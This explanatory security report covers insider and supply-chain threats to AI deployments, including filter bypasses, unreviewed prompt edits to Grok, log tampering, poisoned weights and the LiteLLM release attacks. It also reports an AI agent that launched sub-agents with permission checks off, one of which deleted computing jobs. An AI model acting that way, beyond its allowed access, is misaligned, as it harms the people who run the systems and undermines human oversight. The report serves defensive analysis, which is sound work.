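# Compromised operators and compromised vendor binaries as threats to deployed AI systems

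## What an AI deployment trusts

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the software, machines and people that make it available to users. Outsiders can attack it by sending hostile prompts or by breaking in over the network. Compromised operators and compromised vendor binaries threaten it from the inside. An operator is a person or account with legitimate power to administer the system, for example to change its configuration, install software on it or access the model's weights. The weights are the trained numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run the model elsewhere. An operator is compromised when their powers serve an attacker, whether through malice, coercion, impersonation or stolen credentials. A vendor binary is ready-to-run software from a supplier, such as a package, an update, a command-line tool or a container (a program bundled with everything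 it needs to run). It is compromised if an attacker altered it before it reached the deployment.

Firewalls and passwords do little against a compromised operator, who logs in with valid credentials, or a compromised vendor binary, which arrives through the normal update process. Other defences include signed binaries, signed records of how a supplier built its software, two-person approval of sensitive actions, and hardware that reports which programs a machine has loaded. How well each works depends on what else the deployment relies on.

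### One request through a hosted model

The running example is Norbury, a fictional company that sells an AI assistant built on a model it licenses from an AI laboratory. Fifty people are authorised to access the model. Norbury bought its inference server, the program that loads the weights and answers requests, from a vendor called Tarn, which sends out new versions as compiled binaries. The weights fill 2 terabytes, which holds one trillion parameters at two bytes each. That size is realistic, since today's largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

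A request begins in a client tool, which may be a web page, a phone app or a command-line program on the user's machine. Norbury's developers build it largely from open-source packages, and anyone who can publish an update controls what every user's copy sends. An update can also affect the quality of the model's answers. In March and April 2026 Anthropic made three changes to its programming tool Claude Code and related products. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, one had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from resumed sessions, and one added word limits to the standing instructions. Users complained of worse answers, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the servers that run the model were unaffected.

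The request next reaches a gateway, which checks the user's credentials and decides which copy of the model will answer. Norbury's infrastructure staff write the routing rules, but the gateway program usually comes from elsewhere, often from the open-source project Envoy. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that routing rules can send traffic to a different version of a model without any change to the model file. A mistake at this step can spread quickly. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

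A safety filter checks the request, and later the answer, against rules about harmful content. It may be a second model, or a bought or open-source program such as Guardrails AI. Norbury's safety team sets the rules, and anyone who can edit them can weaken the filter for everyone or for one chosen customer. Exemptions for individual customers are normal, so someone legitimately has the power to grant them. For example, Anthropic lets vetted customers bypass some of its filters (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic, 2025).

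Norbury then places its system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, in front of the user's text. Product staff write the prompt, and a framework such as LangChain joins it to the conversation and to any documents the assistant looks up. The prompt is plain text, so a reviewer can read it and compare versions, but can't be sure from reading it how the model will behave. For example, the word limits that Anthropic added to Claude Code passed several weeks of internal testing before one of a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop.

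The combined text goes to Tarn's inference server. Tarn decides what the server's code does, while Norbury's engineers choose the version and settings. The server relies on an operating system, drivers for the graphics processors (GPUs) and mathematical libraries, nearly all from other suppliers. The inference server is the most sensitive point on the path. A neural network's arithmetic needs direct access to both the inputs and the weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that methods for computing on encrypted numbers were too immature for the scale of AI inference. Tarn's program therefore handles every customer's text and the whole model unencrypted. It also determines the final output. A wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers in August 2025 put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program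 for a particular chip, sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

The weights come from the laboratory, and the fifty authorised people can copy or replace them. Engineers may also convert the file with third-party tools, for instance by rounding its numbers to save memory, and the result often keeps the original's name. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish artefacts such as prompts and scripts, whose behaviour a reader can work out by inspection, from trained artefacts, whose behaviour nobody can work out that way. A reviewer can spot a sentence added to a system prompt but has no comparable way to find a behaviour added to a trillion weights.

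Logs record the request, the answer and any errors, usually through third-party software such as Grafana Loki or OpenTelemetry. They are worth stealing because they hold customers' private text. They are also the evidence for any later investigation, so an operator who can edit them can remove the traces of their other actions.

To measure how much software such systems involve, Cesarano and Monperrus traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects with documented production use, chosen to fill every role from data collection to serving. The projects list 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies gives 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code, with nearly four lines in the dependencies for every line in the chosen projects. The count omits the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++. Norbury trains no models and would need only part of this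 stack, but even that part is more code than a company of ordinary size could read.

### What a threat model states

Nobody can defend every part of an AI deployment against everyone, so security engineers write a threat model. It lists the assets, the adversaries, the components the defence relies on, and the attacks the defence does not cover.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends considering assets before attacks. Norbury's assets are the licensed weights, its customers' prompts and answers, the assistant's correct behaviour, and the running service.

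LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* defines an adversary as anyone who intentionally breaks into systems, alone or in a group, for example to steal information, blackmail a company or deny others a service. Designers need to know more than the adversary's goal, so a threat model also states what the adversary can reach and how much money and skill it has. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by access into outsiders, insiders, intermediaries who handle software on its way to the deployment, and end users who abuse the access they have. An attack through a tampered inference server fits the intermediary class well, but the administrator of a running service has no obvious place, because the paper's insiders work on the development side, for instance labelling training data. Resources matter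 as much as access, but few companies plan for the opponents assumed in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which sets its requirements against the world's most cyber-capable institutions and places their expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

The trusted set of an AI deployment consists of the people, software and hardware whose failure alone would break a security claim. Ross Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?* adopts the definition of the US National Security Agency (NSA), under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an NSA employee caught selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. The official US glossary entry, NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, covers hardware, firmware (the software built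 into devices) and software, but not people. Leaving people out would be a serious omission in this report, so Anderson's broader view, which counts staff and users as parts of the system, fits better.

If each of the fifty can copy the file alone, the claim that nobody outside Norbury will obtain the weights depends on trusting all fifty, as well as Tarn's binary and the operating system under it. The risk grows with the size of this trusted set. If, for illustration, each account has a 1% chance of compromise in a year and the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of the fifty accounts is compromised that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

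A security design has to leave some attacks out of scope. *SSL and TLS*, a book on encrypted Internet connections, warns in its section *The Internet Threat Model* that designers who skip this step typically end in deadlock, trying to counter every possible threat. The same section says that most designers of Internet protocols assume the computers at both ends are secure. Rescorla and Korver (2003) made this assumption part of the Internet's formal standards process in *Security Considerations Guidelines*; in the wording that Farrell (2019) quotes, the end systems "have not themselves been compromised." A compromised operator or vendor binary breaks that assumption, because an encrypted connection to Norbury protects a customer's text only until it arrives.

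AI companies differ in whom and what they trust. The safeguards that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 aimed to protect weights against criminals, corporate spies and untargeted state attacks. They did not cover insiders with access to the systems that process the weights, a description that would include all fifty people at Norbury. Cohere's *Security Model* for one of its hosted services is meant to protect the customer's prompts and responses, and it lists Cohere's own staff, the cloud provider and the network among the possible attackers. Cohere instead trusts processors and GPUs with special protections, an Intel service that checks the evidence they produce, the pipeline that builds the software, the software images and the customer's own computer. This removes the operators from the trusted set but increases reliance on chip makers and the build process. Cohere also lists the remaining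 risks: leaks through timing and similar side effects, attacks by someone with deep physical access to the hardware, visible traffic patterns, and the ability of whoever runs the machines to switch them off.

### Theft, altered behaviour and lost service

An attacker who controls an operator or a binary can do three kinds of harm, and a defence against one may be useless against another.

The first is theft of the weights or of customers' data. A thief with the weights can run the model on other machines without Norbury's filters and monitoring, and Norbury can't take the copy back. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* distinguishes theft at rest, which targets stored files and keys, from theft at runtime, when a compromised process holds the decrypted data. Encrypting the disk stops only theft at rest. Tarn's server has to decrypt the weights to work, so a tampered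 version could steal them without access to the disk.

Altered behaviour means that the assistant still answers, but with a filter off, a changed system prompt, or different weights under the same name. Such changes can be hard to notice. The first of Anthropic's three bugs in 2025 appeared on August 5, but the company didn't start investigating until late August. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Those bugs were accidental and annoyed many users. Someone making a deliberate change could limit it to a few users or topics, and it would presumably stay hidden for longer.

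Lost service is the easiest of the three to notice. An operator can shut the machines down, and a faulty or hostile update can crash them. The effects may be serious if people depend on the system. Anderson recalls that several British hospitals closed their networks in May 2017 to contain the WannaCry malware. They then had to close their emergency departments, because X-ray images reached the operating theatres through a distant server.

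### Hashes, keys and signatures

Most of the defences against these harms use a few ideas from cryptography. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called the hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, which programmers usually write as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives one that looks unrelated:

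| Input | SHA-256 hash (first 16 of 64 characters) |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

The two words differ by a single bit. Likewise, changing one byte of Norbury's 2-terabyte file changes its hash. Finding a different file with the same hash by trial and error would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

A hash involves no secret, so anyone can calculate one. An attacker who replaces Tarn's binary on a download page can also replace the hash printed next to it. A key pair deals with this problem by using two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner gives to everyone. In a sound scheme, nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

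To sign a new binary, Tarn's computer calculates the file's hash and combines it with Tarn's private key. Tarn ships the resulting digital signature with the file. Norbury's computer calculates the hash of the file it received and uses Tarn's public key to check that the signature matches. If someone altered the file on the way, the check fails, and an attacker without the private key cannot produce a new signature that would pass. Norbury can't tell from the check whether the file was sound when Tarn signed it.

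These checks assume that the cryptography is sound. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list advances in code-breaking and quantum computing among the risks to any system of this kind, and note that an attacker who can find two inputs with the same hash could forge signatures. A more ordinary weakness is that Norbury must also trust the program that performs the check and the stored copy of Tarn's public key, both of which are on its own machines. An operator who can replace either one can make any file pass.

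## The compromised operator and who counts as an insider

Letting a tampered file through has the same result whether the operator is a resentful engineer, an engineer whose family someone has threatened, or a stranger using an engineer's password. In each case the attacker gains whatever the account can do, so it makes sense to define a compromised operator by the account's permissions rather than by motive. Motive still matters when a company estimates how likely an attack is, but it has little bearing on how much damage the attack could do.

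The AI industry also uses "operator" in a sense that this report does not. Anthropic, for example, uses the word for a business customer that builds a product on a model and writes the system prompt.

### How an operator comes to serve an attacker

Operators can end up serving an attacker in four main ways. An honest mistake can look like a compromise from the outside, but it isn't one because there is no attacker.

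| Kind | Who is at the keyboard | Do they intend harm? | A check that tends to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious employee | The employee | Yes | Login checks, because the credentials are genuine |
| Coerced employee | The employee | No | Background checks at hiring |
| Impostor hire | A stranger with a false identity | Yes | Login checks, because the employer issued the account |
| Stolen account | An outsider | Yes | Vetting of staff |
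| Honest mistake | The employee | No | Any search for hostile intent |

Companies often classify these events by how the attacker gets in. In its May 2025 report on weight security, Anthropic puts phishing for passwords under attacks on employee devices, and coercing employees under physical attacks, alongside office break-ins. It lists attackers who start with limited but legitimate access and expand it separately, under privilege escalation. This grouping helps in choosing physical and device security, but all three routes can give someone hostile an engineer's access, and what happens next depends on what that access allows.

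Some controls work against stolen credentials but hardly at all against a malicious employee. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists two. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks even if the credentials are valid. Both make a stolen password much less useful to a thief in another country, but a malicious employee can log in again every hour from an approved office.

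An impostor hire also gets past both controls, because the employer issues the laptop. In July 2024 the American security-training company KnowBe4 reported that it had hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. The applicant had passed a background check and four video interviews. KnowBe4 noticed only when the new laptop started loading malware.

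Impostors are harder to catch among outside contractors because another company hires them. Anthropic uses vendors to supply people who rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic now believes an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026, for instance as a tester who tries to provoke harmful answers. Such a job normally lets someone use a model but not administer it, though it would still give an attacker initial inside access.

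Honest mistakes can be hard to tell from attacks afterwards. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, describes how an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks.) Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Nobody was logging this employee's use of AI, so Anthropic found out about the agents only because of the deletion. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

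The case also shows why the definition of an operator includes accounts as well as people. An agent that works through an employee's account has that employee's powers, whatever its intentions.

### Powers that don't involve the weights

Anthropic's May 2025 security standard focuses on model weights, though Anthropic describes protecting them as only one part of a wider security programme. At Norbury, an operator could do a lot of harm without opening the weights file.

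The simplest method is to edit the system prompt. A sentence or two is enough to make the assistant recommend a particular product or avoid a subject, and the change immediately applies to every new conversation. The model file doesn't change, so checking its hash won't reveal the edit.

An operator can also switch off a safety filter, and an accident at Anthropic suggests how long this could go unnoticed. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the company's human-feedback vendors. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged around 133 million messages and answers with the models. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged.

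Anthropic could investigate only because it still had the raw transcripts. It searched them with another model, which marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. A malicious operator who controlled the same setting could have caused the same eleven-month gap in filtering, and would not have needed a second step to hide it.

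Routing allows a more selective change. Norbury's infrastructure staff could send one customer's requests to a second copy of the model with a different prompt or different weights. Everyone else would still reach the original, including anyone testing the service from an ordinary account. Such tests give little assurance unless the tester knows that their requests reach the same copy as the customer's.

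Finally, an operator can read customers' private text in the logs without changing anything a user could notice. Many engineers legitimately read logs to find faults, so a single improper search is hard to distinguish from the proper ones.

### The changes to Grok's prompt

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, has twice attributed a change in Grok's system prompt to someone who acted without permission. In February 2025 users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied on the social network X that a former OpenAI employee had made the change without asking anyone, in the belief that it would help. xAI removed the instruction.

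In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI publicly attributed this to an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and bypassed the company's prompt review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not say who made the change or why.

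A definition of an insider based on motive fits these two cases poorly. If Babuschkin's account is right, the February employee broke the rules while trying to help and was not working for an attacker. xAI's statement is compatible with the May change having come from a malicious employee, a thief using a stolen account, or another employee who meant well.

In February, one xAI employee could rewrite the instructions of a widely used chatbot without asking anyone. In May, xAI had a review process, but at least one account could put a change live without going through it. The ability to make changes without review was a weakness whether or not the May case was a compromise in the strict sense, which nobody outside xAI can determine.

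The May change also shows the difference between what a company's rules allow and what its accounts can do. A rule that every change must be reviewed limits an operator's power only if the software blocks unreviewed changes. A threat model should therefore list what each account can do, which may be much more than the rules permit.

Whether a change is unauthorised also depends on whose permission counts. If xAI's management had approved the same text in May, the company would have had no breach to report, but people who asked Grok about baseball would still have got the same strange answers. Norbury's management could likewise approve a change that harms its customers.

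### The contractors' API key

In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a service. The contractors used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. According to The Next Web, this access was available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological content. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors took no model weights and reached no customer data. Anthropic disclosed the incident on August 14.

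The contractors were insiders in the ordinary sense, since they had legitimate access to one of the systems that Anthropic relied on. By the definition used here, though, they were not compromised operators but users who misused a credential. The key gave them the powers of a user, on models they were not supposed to use. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is reports that it let anyone edit a prompt, change a filter, redirect traffic or read other people's logs.

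Operators normally vet a customer before granting permission to use a model without filters. The contractors did not have to persuade or hack anyone to get unfiltered access, because the filters were already off across the vendors' traffic. Anyone who considered only the contractors' own powers would have underestimated the risk, which came partly from an earlier mistake by people with more power.

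### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specifies which insiders its protections for model weights are meant to stop. The policy sets stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, and its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections apply to Anthropic's more capable models. A footnote in the May 2025 version, reprinted in Anthropic's report of that month, divides insiders into two groups. "Basic" insiders have no lasting or temporary access to systems that process the weights, while "sophisticated" insiders have lasting access or can request temporary access. Anthropic promises robust controls against basic insiders but leaves sophisticated insiders and those who work for a foreign state out of scope.

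The labels "sophisticated" and "basic" are misleading because they describe an insider's access, not skill. A careless engineer who can request an hour on an inference machine counts as a sophisticated insider, while a trained spy in the accounts department counts as a basic one. Dividing insiders by access is sensible because access determines what they can do, but it means the promise doesn't cover theft by the people best placed to steal the weights.

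Anthropic does take measures against this group. An employee who needs the model weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. The exclusion means only that Anthropic does not claim these measures would stop a determined, sophisticated insider.

Before May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The new version excluded sophisticated insiders whether or not a state was behind them. Anthropic described the revision as minor, but it greatly increased the number of people excluded, from a few hypothetical agents of foreign governments to everyone who could get access to the relevant machines. In the same month, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus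 4.

The February 2026 Risk Report keeps the exclusion but words it in two slightly different ways. In one appendix, Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access" to systems that process the weights. In another, it repeats the older definition, which also covers insiders who can request temporary access. The older definition clearly excludes engineers who have no persistent access but can request an hour's access when they need it, while the other wording excludes them only if they count as "sophisticated".

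Anthropic also gives a blunter reason than before for excluding some attackers. In its 2025 policy, it left out the most capable state programmes on the grounds that tests should show the model would add little to the harm they could already do. In its 2026 report, it groups nation-state attackers with sophisticated insiders and says that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." This reason reflects the limits of Anthropic's defences and gives outsiders no grounds to think the excluded people are harmless.

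According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report still excludes sophisticated insiders from its scope, and Anthropic says that no developer of the most advanced models can currently stop them or nation-state attackers who use new methods. The report lists ten security controls but redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so an outsider can't tell how much the controls would hinder an employee with access.

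Anthropic has a more ambitious plan, quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, both humans and AI systems. It intends to have this in place by the time its models can automate much of AI research. Anthropic also recommends stronger protection against insiders to the industry than it claims for itself. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of the policy recommends that AI companies protect themselves against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

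### The dispute over cloud staff

AI companies run many of their models on rented machines maintained by people who work for other companies. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably in breach of its own policy because of these outside workers.

Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams. Habryka took this to include teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres hold copies of the weights so that their customers can use Claude. He argued that such a team, if backed by a senior executive, would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, since the company could, for example, alter its own entry logs. A competent team with that access could then extract the weights from a machine running the model. He pointed out that the confidential-inference paper by Pattern Labs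 and Anthropic describes the measures needed to prevent this, and that most of them were not yet standard in data centres.

The argument also depends on cloud staff not being insiders. If they are, the May 2025 change excludes any of them who can reach the machines, and Anthropic has broken no promise. Habryka said that he and everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors.

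Two people at Anthropic replied with different arguments. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applies the ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including the cloud. This fits the May 2025 report, in which Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against their own insiders and approval for access. Clinton declined to discuss particular partners, so readers could not check how well the controls work.

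Holden Karnofsky argued that the attack was out of scope. He thought it natural to group everyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. At current capabilities, he mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists.

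They also disagreed about how many people Karnofsky's definition covered. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000, whereas he and other readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and that most of those who met the definition worked at Anthropic.

The size of the group matters even if each member is very trustworthy. Suppose each person has a 0.01% chance of being compromised in a year, a hundredth of the rate assumed for Norbury, and the cases are independent. The chance of at least one compromise that year is then about 0.7% among 75 people and about 22% among 2,500. Habryka's scenario requires an executive and a team, so these figures don't give its probability, but they show why a company should know which of the two groups it has left out.

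Habryka and Karnofsky had been counting different people. Habryka was following the text of the policy, which refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, and a data-centre manager may well have that access. Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He conceded that he had asked around and still did not know why the policy was worded that way.

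On the literal wording, the promise excludes cloud staff who can access the machines, so Anthropic hasn't breached it, but it covers much less than most readers would suppose. On Karnofsky's reading, the excluded group is small, so the promise covers theft by most cloud staff, as possible members of a corporate espionage team. Anthropic then keeps the promise only if those staff can't get the weights out, a conclusion Habryka drew immediately. Anthropic can choose either definition of an insider, but it can't use the broad one to answer the charge of a breach and the narrow one to answer the complaint about how many people are excluded.

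Whether a Google technician is an "insider" is a question of definition, which Anthropic could settle by adding a sentence to its policy. Habryka has the better case on the wording, since a reader who sees "internal employees" in a list of threats would not think of another company's staff. But cloud employees who can install software on the machines that run a model are operators in the sense used here, whatever the policy calls them.

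Neither side had much public evidence on whether cloud staff could extract the weights. Karnofsky guessed that it would be quite difficult for people without authorised access, but said he was not confident. Habryka, who said he had spent a few dozen hours thinking about the subject, guessed that it would be fairly easy. Another commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro hardware, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and to an outside review that found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access to a machine have a long history of defeating such protections.

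The likelihood of such a theft is also a factual question. Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He compared such a theft to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, a fraud that executives committed despite its enormous costs. He and Karnofsky both thought an attempt unlikely. Karnofsky's doubts are a good reason to spend security money elsewhere, but they don't affect whether Anthropic kept its promise, because the promise covered named classes of attacker, with no exception for those with little motive.

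Another participant in the discussion under Habryka's post raised a different objection. The policy's scope includes criminal gangs, which commonly break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. If a large share of technical staff are sophisticated insiders, it is hard to see how Anthropic can be highly protected against the gangs without also being protected against the staff. This is probably the most serious problem with the exclusion, and it doesn't depend on anyone's view of Amazon or Google. A control on an engineer's account works much the same whether the engineer or a thief is logged in. The thief may be clumsier and easier to spot, but a company that can't stop the engineer should not be very confident that it can stop the thief.

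Anthropic's later publications give each side some support. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic warns in its August 2026 Risk Report that it is adding computing power from providers whose security is at uneven stages of development, and that the incentive to steal weights grows as other ways of copying a model become harder. Clinton's claim that the same requirements apply everywhere can still be true, but they may not produce equal security at every provider. Karnofsky had said he would press for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy. In its February 2026 Risk Report, three months after the exchange, Anthropic still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", without saying whether they must be its own employees.

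## The compromised vendor binary and where tampering enters

An attacker who can't compromise anyone at Norbury can still target its suppliers. Tarn's engineers never log in to Norbury's machines, but their program runs there, with access to the weights and to every customer's text. An attacker can alter that program at any point before delivery, including in the source code Tarn builds it from. The binary counts as compromised only if Tarn itself didn't intend the change.

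### Flaws, hostile vendors and poisoned weights

Norbury could easily mistake some other problems for a compromised binary. The most common is an accidental flaw. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to many AI providers, had such a flaw in March 2026. When used with certain safety filters, it could write users' passwords and API keys into its logs in readable form, according to its maker's incident report (LiteLLM, 2026). Upgrading stops a flaw from doing further harm, but it can't undo a compromise, because the malicious version may already have sent the customer's secrets to the attacker. After a later attack on the same gateway, a researcher at the security firm Aikido advised everyone who had installed the malicious version to also replace their credentials, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this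 year* (2026).

If Tarn's management decided to ship code that copies its customers' weights, the binary would be malicious but not compromised in the sense used here. It would still pass most software checks, which can establish only that a file really came from the vendor. If a single Tarn engineer secretly added the same code, that engineer would be a compromised operator at Tarn, and Norbury would receive a compromised binary.

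An attacker poisons weights by interfering with training, for instance by planting harmful examples in the data. Even an uncompromised inference server then reproduces the hidden behaviour. Norbury could distinguish poisoned weights from a compromised server by running the same weights on a server it knows to be clean. If the bad behaviour persists, the weights are the source.

### The route from source code to a running program

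Tarn's program passes through seven stages on its way to Norbury, and an attacker can enter at any of them.

| Stage | What an attacker must control | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Source: developers write and merge code | An account that can merge changes, or a reviewer's trust | Anyone who reads the changes |
| Dependencies: the vendor adds other people's packages and tools | Any one of those packages or tools | Their maintainers, or a vendor that examines new versions |
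| Build: automated steps turn the source into a binary | The build machine, its settings or its stored files | Anyone who rebuilds the program and compares |
| Signing: the vendor signs the binary | The signing key, or the pipeline that uses it | The vendor, if it reviews each signature |
| Distribution: the vendor uploads the file | An account that can upload or replace files | Customers who kept the original hash |
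| Update: the customer's machines fetch a new version | The version label or update server, or nothing more if machines always take the newest release | Staff who review version changes |
| Installation: the new files arrive, and setup scripts run | The package's setup script, or the customer's machine | The customer's own monitoring |

Each stage normally passes on whatever it receives, so if an attacker changes the source, the vendor will build, sign and distribute the change like any other. Tampering at an early stage therefore gets past more of the later checks, but it can take much longer to arrange. The attacker who planted a backdoor in the compression library XZ Utils in 2024 first spent over two years earning the trust of its maintainer.

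Most malware on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, is in newly created packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) contrasts this with malware that attackers insert into packages already in wide use. The second kind is more dangerous for a company like Norbury because its staff cannot avoid it by checking the spelling of a name or choosing reputable projects.

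### LiteLLM in March 2026

The first of two attacks on LiteLLM that year came through Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM's build pipeline used to scan software for known flaws. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the pipeline installed the newest Trivy release each time, without specifying a version or checking a hash. On March 19 attackers published a malicious release of Trivy. LiteLLM believes the attackers used it to obtain the credentials to publish LiteLLM's packages.

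On March 24, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that they bypassed the company's official build process and did not change its source code. People who ran the official container were safe because its build pinned dependencies to specific versions and did not use the malicious packages.

Requesting a particular version of Trivy would not always have kept out the malicious code. On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, developers can attach a tag, such as a version number, to a particular state of the code. Someone with enough access can later move the tag to different code. The attackers moved 75 of the 76 tags on the component that runs Trivy in automated builds, according to The Hacker News' *Trivy Security Scanner GitHub Actions Breached* (2026). Projects that requested an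 old version of this component by one of those tags got the malicious code.

Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, had dealt with another break-in a few weeks earlier. It took several days to replace its credentials, so an attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to steal the new ones. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. Aqua's mistake put LiteLLM's users at risk, although many of them had probably never heard of Trivy.

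The malicious versions searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A domain's presence in the archive shows that some data connected with the company leaked, but not that anyone broke into the company's main systems.

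### LiteLLM in October 2026

After March, LiteLLM tightened its release process by releasing from a private repository, signing its containers, and publishing only through an account tied to one laptop in the office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. On October 21 the pipeline still "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0, as LiteLLM put it.

The cause was a leak five months old. On May 27 the company accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to a system that runs its AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and identified the exposed keys that they needed to cancel, but they never cancelled the master key. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces what happened next:

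1. On October 10, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the agent system. There the attacker found a GitHub token that let the agents propose changes to code. It belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's full powers, far more than the agents needed.
2. The attacker used those powers to steal the tokens of two engineers.
3. On the morning of October 21 the attacker overrode the protection on the release code and pointed the pipeline at a lookalike repository called "Berri-AI/litellm". The real one is "BerriAI/litellm", without the hyphen.
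4. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Approval normally needed the account on the office laptop, but the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes.
5. Within a quarter of an hour of publication, the attacker deleted the records of the release runs.

LiteLLM's official source code for version 1.107.0 was clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the tampering. This time the containers were malicious too, because the same pipeline had built them. Using the official container had protected customers in March, but in October container users were exposed unless they stayed on an older version or used the private registry for enterprise customers.

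The attack also shows how compromised operators can lead to a compromised binary. The attacker used three engineers' accounts at LiteLLM to produce a malicious release for LiteLLM's users. Attackers can also enter a build without stolen accounts. In May 2026 they published malicious releases of the JavaScript project TanStack by tampering with files that its pipeline had stored for reuse, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*.

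### OVHcloud's swapped files

An attacker can also tamper with a binary after the vendor has published it. The French cloud company OVHcloud publishes a command-line tool that customers use to manage their rented servers. On October 19, 2026, an attacker replaced the files of five versions, some of which had been public since April. Help Net Security's *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* (2026) reports that the attacker used a contributor's GitHub account and did not alter the source code or the build pipeline. GitHub has a setting that prevents changes to published releases, but OVHcloud had not turned it on.

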